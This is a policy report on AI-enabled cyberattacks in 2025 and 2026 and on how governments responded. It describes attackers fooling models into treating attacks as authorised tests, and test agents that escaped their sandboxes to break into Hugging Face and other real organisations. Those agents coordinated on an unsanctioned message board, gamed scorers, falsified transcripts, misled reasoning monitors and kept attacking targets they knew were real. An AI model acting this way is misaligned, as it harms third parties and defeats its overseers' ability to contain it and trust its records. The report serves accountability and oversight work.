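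Security researchers had a related complaint, that Anthropic's report gave defenders little they could use. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their systems for them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* noted that Anthropic had left these out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, found nothing in the report that defenders could act on and said existing tools could already detect the techniques. One consultant quoted by The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often humans had to intervene and which tasks AI had really accelerated.

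Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. That helps some potential victims, but it doesn't let outsiders check the accusation. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since a model that can do the work of a hacking team is an impressive product. But Anthropic also admitted in its report that spies had fooled Claude and that Claude had made things up, which makes the product look worse. The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described it. The claim about China is plausible, but the public can't verify it.

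Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted the US government to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude worked well for the task and the hackers expected to avoid detection for a while.

Congress took up the matter within two weeks. On 26 November, three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic, Google and the security company Quantum Xchange to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). In their announcement, they accepted Anthropic's attribution by calling the campaign a "PRC Cyber Operation" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). But committee members can't speak for the US government, and neither could the two Democrats who blamed Russia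 in September 2016.

The hearing took place on 17 December, 34 days after the disclosure. The agenda also included quantum computing and cloud services, according to the official record (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2025). Members concentrated on Anthropic's report, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Logan Graham of Anthropic asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" through which companies could report new AI threats. Andy Ogles, chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee, said it might form a working group, Axios reported.

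### The intrusion in Taiwan

In the second week of August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had broken into Taiwanese government systems in early July. Dream had found the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes 12 waves of attacks over roughly four days, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or techniques. The agents mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack, but the detailed figures come from Dream.

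The agents exploited ordinary weaknesses. One interface gave out employees' names and usernames to anyone who asked, and many passwords followed a pattern based on employee numbers. The agents guessed these passwords and solved the picture puzzles meant to keep automated programs out. Employees could move between government systems without logging in again, so 84 of the 85 accounts also gave the agents access to internal systems.

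Dream's evidence of autonomy is strong in some respects. The agents ranked possible attacks by how many steps they had already confirmed and how likely each attack was to be blocked. They searched security publications for techniques suited to the government's software and used what they learned in the next wave. They also discarded seven false findings, including an apparent database flaw that turned out to be a slow email server. In 2025, human operators had to catch Claude's mistakes. If Dream's account is accurate, attackers now need to do much less checking.

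But "fully autonomous" overstates the AI's role. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, preferred "near-autonomous". He told SC Media that people had chosen the targets, set the goals and assembled the system. The attackers had also reportedly persuaded the underlying model that the operation was an authorised security test, much as the hackers had done with Claude. The ministry, which could examine the affected systems, described a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. Dream's account relies heavily on the attackers' files, which may not record everything that people did by hand.

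The ministry said the attack came from overseas but did not name a country. Many experts suspected China. Dream noticed that the internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, while the analysis of the targets was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. That suggests a Chinese-speaking operator but doesn't show that a government was involved. Attackers can also plant such clues, as they did in Olympic Destroyer. The ministry may have lacked the evidence to name a country. Fear of offending Beijing doesn't easily explain its decision, because Taiwan's intelligence service regularly blames China for cyberattacks.

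The practical response was faster than the public one. The ministry's monitoring units noticed unusual activity in July, and it began issuing advisories on 20 July, about three weeks before Dream's report. By mid-August the ministry had finished its investigation and the affected agencies had repaired their systems. The ministry also introduced guidance on AI threats and arrangements for agencies to share intelligence. Still, the four days of attacks that Dream documented had ended before the first advisory.

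### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion within minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had been preparing for months, according to the company's account, summarised in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026).

In June a Binance engineer clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a fake version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer and passwords, but the hackers had learned what the engineer's job was. In September they posed as recruiters and interviewed a second engineer, who downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code onto a work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, which they then used to compromise the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first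 engineer's computer held a credential for installing programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later the hackers used it to run the script that emptied the wallets.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's own AI. The fake recruiter, the infected download and the reused credentials were all familiar, and "none of it required a model," Segal said. Constantin (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. AI may therefore have helped with the fake interviews, but the hackers could have run them without it.

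The laundering does not change this picture much. The analysis company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through about 12,000 cryptocurrency wallets. Its co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought ordinary automation with human oversight was more likely than an AI agent (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Segal's argument is therefore mostly right, though the AI tool still mattered because it gave the hackers a path to the computer that held the credential they needed.

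The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October, two days after the theft, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). Its alert stated plainly that North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). A late accusation would have been much less useful, because the alert also listed the addresses the thieves were using and asked cryptocurrency companies to block them. Some platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions.

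The Secret Service said it had helped freeze a significant portion of the money within minutes. On 23 November, 25 days after the theft, American prosecutors announced an action to take legal control of more than $1.1 billion of it. By then the United States had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, nearly half the total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

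The diplomatic response was slower. On 7 November the State Department urged all UN members to enforce existing sanctions on North Korea and recommended that they coordinate their national sanctions. The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026) reported that South Korea was still considering new sanctions of its own.

### Whether AI changed the response

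The days below count from the robocalls, Anthropic's report and the Binance theft.

| Incident | What AI did | Who named a culprit | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire robocall | Cloned a voice | State attorney general, day 16 | FCC ruling, day 18 |
| Espionage with Claude | Most of the tactical work | Anthropic, day 0 | House hearing, day 34 |
| Taiwan intrusion | Much of the intrusion | Taiwan named no country | Advisories from 20 July, before Dream's report |
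| Binance theft | Gave access to two computers | FBI, day 2 | Forfeiture action, day 25 |

AI has not visibly changed how fast governments respond to deliberate attacks. The FCC and the FBI were the quickest to act publicly, in the two cases where AI played the smallest role. The FCC had a law it could apply, and the FBI had money to recover and years of experience with the same hackers.

The FBI was already getting faster at accusing this North Korean group, known as TraderTraitor. In May 2024 the group stole $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM, according to The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor*. The United States and Japan jointly accused it that December, about seven months later (FBI, 2024). After the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the FBI accused the group in five days. Coordinating with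 Japan may have slowed the first accusation, but a hijacked AI tool can't explain why the FBI was already much faster by 2025.

The responses have also changed little in form. Regulators reinterpreted a law, Congress held a hearing, a ministry issued advisories and prosecutors pursued stolen money. Governments had done all of these things before AI was involved. Private companies had also accused states before, as when Mandiant accused China in 2013.

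The main difference is what an AI company can see and do. Anthropic could examine the attackers' instructions to Claude and close their accounts without waiting for a government, but only because it ran the model they were using. The attackers in Taiwan built their system on open-source agent software, which they could keep using even if its makers objected. If hackers also run the AI model on their own computers, no AI company will be able to notice the attack or stop it.

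More autonomous attacks may also leave different clues about who is responsible. Klein could point to the Claude hackers' office hours partly because people had to keep approving the next step. Agents that work through the night would leave no such pattern. But agents write detailed records of their work, and in the Taiwan case Dream found its clue about the operators' language in those records.

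## Who noticed when AI agents broke into real systems?

People planned the intrusion in Taiwan and the theft from Binance. In other incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations without anyone intending it, mostly while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability. The victims had no reason to suspect the developers, and the developers often didn't know about the break-ins either. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but most of the other break-ins with known dates went unnoticed for weeks or months, until the developer searched its own records.

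### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. From 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents read limited internal data and copied four private collections of source code.

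Hugging Face, the victim, noticed first. Much of the attack took place on a weekend. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the victim's later report by the software company noze, explains that several security tools produced warnings that nobody combined in time. Hugging Face's security team cut off the intruders on 13 July, about two and a half days after they first extracted secrets from its servers.

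Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, correctly identified the intruder as a system of AI agents, based on a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company did not know whose agents they were. It assumed that an outside attacker had either broken the safeguards on a commercial model or used a model that anyone can download. This was reasonable, because people had directed the espionage campaign that used Claude, the best-known earlier case. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, including the FBI, according to The Decoder.

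OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had taken them. OpenAI realised from this that it was the source of the intrusion, according to the programmer Simon Willison's account of a conference talk by the company (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face also had a clue, because its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

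OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, five days after the victim's disclosure. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert of 19 July was internal, but it came from a later attack on OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

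The agents also used four accounts at four online services other than Hugging Face. The credentials for those accounts were already exposed on the internet. OpenAI was still notifying service owners on 28 July.

### Why earlier warnings did not stop the tests

OpenAI saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to get around its lack of internet access because its task depended on files it could not reach. On 12 May, another agent left a note on a shared internal service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Others found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

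A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the shared service. This time responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, removed the agents' access, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents were back on the internet.

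OpenAI said that the leaders of the July response had not known about the message board or understood why communication between agents mattered. The on-call staff had made that connection a week earlier, so part of the company's difficulty was passing on what its own people had found. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company believed it had fixed the problem. It had repaired the flaw the agents were using, but the same kind of agents returned to the same kind of tasks and found another way out. The warnings were probably also easier to dismiss because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses.

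OpenAI had systems that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but early detection is easier to show afterwards because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. The company now says some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

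### What the outside reviewers covered

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on their own AI agents for the analysis, and described these as often unreliable.

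About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, which corrected OpenAI's first account, given in July, that they were after test solutions. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

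OpenAI chose the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the review also did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the tests continue.

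OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The reviewers also acknowledged a concern that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time. They stood by their findings but said this concern had affected some judgement calls in the drafting. OpenAI separately brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings.

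### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

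In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden code. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It collected credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. The library's automatic defences detected this part of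 the attack and removed the program after about an hour, but they could not show who was behind it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped after concluding that its target was real.

The first review missed a fourth incident because the AI-driven search used to select transcripts left out a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic found those tests in August while gathering material for METR. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious as these four. It says it has notified everyone affected.

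Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because the models had apparently believed that the real internet was part of the exercise. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which its July report had not mentioned.

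Anthropic had these transcripts all along. The company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### The British tests, Meta and Google

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught its own incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. AISI started investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reported. The tests had begun on 25 July, so the agents had been active for three days at most. AISI published its findings on 4 August.

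AISI had run two hacking challenges 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to an AISI statement quoted by the security researcher Bruce Schneier in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what was off limits there, so they did not have to escape. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

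It is harder to establish when Meta's case was noticed. The Information reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an unidentified company during a security test and changed its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's model had done something similar, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

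Some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power, according to the legal news service Out-Law. That seems unlikely for the Hugging Face incident, because the victim went to law enforcement before OpenAI knew it was involved. It also seems unlikely for AISI, because it has no model to sell.

### Agents and government offices

The slowest notification with a known date was to a government. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August. It told the Australian government through a general inbox on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery and 84 days after the intrusion.

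The first delay resembles Anthropic's, since nobody was looking for the intrusion. The second is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. It had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI needed its help to cancel credentials. OpenAI had no similar pressure to act quickly in Australia. A general inbox is also a poor place for an urgent warning, because the person who reads it may not know what the message means or who should act on it.

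Some harmful acts by agents would not look like break-ins. An Anthropic model, for example, submitted false visa applications and sent a tip to the police. Officials who receive an application or a tip have little reason to suspect that an AI agent sent it, and intrusion-detection software would not help them because sending one requires no intrusion.

### The lags, and who held the evidence

The table below covers the incidents whose dates let us calculate a lag in days. Each lag starts at the first unauthorised entry or, in AISI's case, at the start of the tests. Where Anthropic gave only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible lag.

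| Incident | First known to notice | Days until the agent's operator knew | Notification lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim, within about 2.5 days | 9 | 0 |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 54 | 30 |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | Anthropic | 85–114 | 3 |
| Anthropic, fourth | Anthropic | 182–242 | – |
| AISI's tests | AISI | 3 at most | – |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed an intrusion before the agent's operator did. It runs a large computing platform and used AI to monitor its security alerts, so an ordinary company would probably be less likely to notice.

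The developers held most of the evidence. A victim sees commands arriving, often through other people's accounts, as Hugging Face did, while a developer has a transcript of each agent's actions and its written reasons for them. Once the developers looked, OpenAI linked its alert to Hugging Face in about a day, and Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting its review. But OpenAI already had records of the attack when it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, and Anthropic had kept some of its transcripts for about three months or more.

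Anthropic's search was also prompted by someone else's discovery. Anthropic looked because of an announcement by OpenAI, which had recognised its own part because Hugging Face had caught the intruder and could compare findings. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other break-ins might have stayed unknown for longer. This dependence also makes the total number of such incidents uncertain, since a developer that has not searched its records may have incidents it does not know about.

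Transcripts are very good evidence, but agents can interfere with them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, for example by appearing to run one command while running another. These attempts were easy to spot and aimed more at the automatic scorer than at people. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs its monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts the reviewers checked.

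An agent's own explanation can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested its new monitors, which review models' written reasoning after a run, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but would have missed the third, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious program, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

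## What did governments and AI companies do about the 2026 break-ins?

By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, no government had penalised a company over a break-in by its agents. Officials in Washington had opened inquiries and obtained promises, and Australia had announced plans for a new regulator. The European Commission already had the power to fine AI companies and was reportedly preparing formal investigations, but lawyers disagreed about whether the law covered what companies did in testing.

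The companies identified themselves, so nobody had to spend months working out who was responsible, as governments did after WannaCry and SolarWinds. The table counts days from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 13 | House committee asks OpenAI for a briefing | Request |
| 8 September | 49 | Senator Hawley asks OpenAI for documents | Request |
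| 29 September | 70 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 29 September | 70 | A non-profit sues OpenAI in California | Enforceable if the court grants an injunction |
| 30 September | 71 | Senate hearing | None |
| 9 October | 80 | Super Intelligence Force tells companies to report incidents | Described as compulsory, but with no stated penalty |
| 14 October | 85 | EU requests for information become public | Backed by fines if the AI Act applies |
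| 16 October | 87 | US agencies publish ten practices for handling incidents | Voluntary |
| 10 November | 112 | Australia accepts 18 recommendations | Announced |
| 2 December | 134 | House hearing | None |

### Inquiries and a voluntary accord

Congress was the first to respond. On 3 August the House cybersecurity committee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach* (2026). On 8 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, began investigating OpenAI. He asked the company to provide, by 1 October, internal communications, technical information and its leaders' reasons for their decisions, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Neither request could compel OpenAI to answer. A committee would have to issue a subpoena,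 a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and complained that the outside reviewers had seen too little of what led to the attack. The complaint was fair because OpenAI had chosen a review period that left out the May warnings. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so later measures have the term in their names. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into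 systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should also check it, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved.

The second layer might have helped in July, because a team assigned to check the monitoring could have noticed that OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors on the hacking tests. But the accord created no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The vice president likewise said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

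Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing the next day. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, and he proposed a rule for AI companies: "if you break it, you pay for it." Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never make many incidents public, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

### A reporting duty with no stated penalty

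The US government took a firmer tone after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications through a State Department website. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It filed one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic reported the applications to the department on 8 October.

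The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had recently created, responded with a public statement telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and put safeguards in place. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the group's leaders wrote. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties it would impose. The statement also did not define an incident or give a deadline in hours or days.

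The legal basis for the demand is unclear too. The force's leaders referred to a memorandum of understanding with AI companies, presumably the accord, but Mascellino's summary of the accord includes no promise to report incidents to the government. Companies may comply anyway, because the federal government is a large customer and can make their business difficult in other ways. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

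The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including the control of models. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, took on the job of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Neither the report nor the reporting system appears to have been published by early December.

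The day after the meeting, NIST (the government's standards institute), NSA and CISA published more detailed guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Incidents where an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving do not count. The definition does not require harm to a third party, so OpenAI's agents probably caused a control incident in May, when they went online without permission. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

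Several of the practices address failures from the summer. The agencies advise developers to restrict communication between agents, which OpenAI's agents had used to coordinate, and to let agents contact only approved internet addresses where possible. They also advise developers to tell agents what is off limits, which the UK's AI Security Institute had not done in its own tests, and to set up a channel for outsiders to report suspected incidents. Hugging Face had no reason to use such a channel in July because it did not know whose agents had attacked it. The agencies also recommend notifying affected parties and the government, and strengthening containment before restarting the agents.

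The agencies could publish quickly partly because NIST had started on the subject earlier. On 14 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, more than 400 people took part in its workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November and listed further work, including an update of the institute's general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents.

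### Australia's plans

Australia responded to a different break-in, the intrusion into its Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the government about it on 10 September. By 25 September the government was considering rules that would require AI companies to report security breaches by their products, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government also commissioned a rapid review, run by the prime minister's department with several other agencies.

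On 10 November, 61 days after OpenAI's notification, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. The recommendation on reporting was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), but Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented mandatory reporting as decided.

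Australia's planned AI safety regulator would hold every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country to standards set by law, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government also planned "significant penalties". The regulator, standards and penalties all still need legislation.

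The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually make a company liable for a wrong it did not take adequate steps to stop, even if its managers never intended it. That would suit AI-originated incidents better than ordinary hacking laws do. But the government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

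### Europe's power to fine, and the research exemption

The European Union already regulates the most capable models under its AI Act, so it did not need a new law. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first three break-ins. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

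In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed the act's reach. The companies' best defence may be that it does not cover testing. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and all the break-ins at issue happened during tests. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

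The exemption may not protect the companies, for three reasons. First, it may not cover a test of a model that was already on sale in Europe. Second, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents away from the real world, so the Commission would have to argue that what happened matters more than what the companies planned. Third, the act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks that may come from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission has a reasonable case, but a court could still side with the companies.

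### Why the state reporting laws did not apply

Bailey (2026), who writes on AI policy for the American Enterprise Institute, concluded in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would not have required a report of the Hugging Face attack. Bailey did not explain the legal reasoning, but the text of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act suggests what it was.

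Since January 2026 that act has required frontier developers to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Where there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and death or injury results;
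- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three do not apply. Whether the fourth applies is less clear. Chris Painter, president of METR, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Bailey wrote on 27 July, a month before METR and Redwood Research published this evidence. The act excludes deception in a test designed to produce it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A prosecutor would still have to show that the deception raised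 the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could reply that the agents' attempts were clumsy and aimed at an automatic scorer.

New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so it could not have required a report in July whatever its definitions.

Older cybersecurity laws have a different gap. They generally make the victim responsible for reporting, which makes sense when the attacker is a criminal who will not report anything. The American law on critical infrastructure, whose duties were still not in force, and the EU's network security directive both work this way. Neither was written to make an AI company report that its agent had broken into someone else's network, although the company may be the only party that knows.

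### Whether the break-ins were crimes

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would clearly cover a person who did what the agents did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would turn them into something like a confession. The law is harder to apply to OpenAI because nobody there told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

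*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) says prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. A former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit said he would not consider a charge under the act as it stands. The Morris worm case raised a related question. Morris said he had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court ruled in 1991 that this was no defence because he had intended the unauthorised access. In the OpenAI case, no one has shown that a person intended the unauthorised access.

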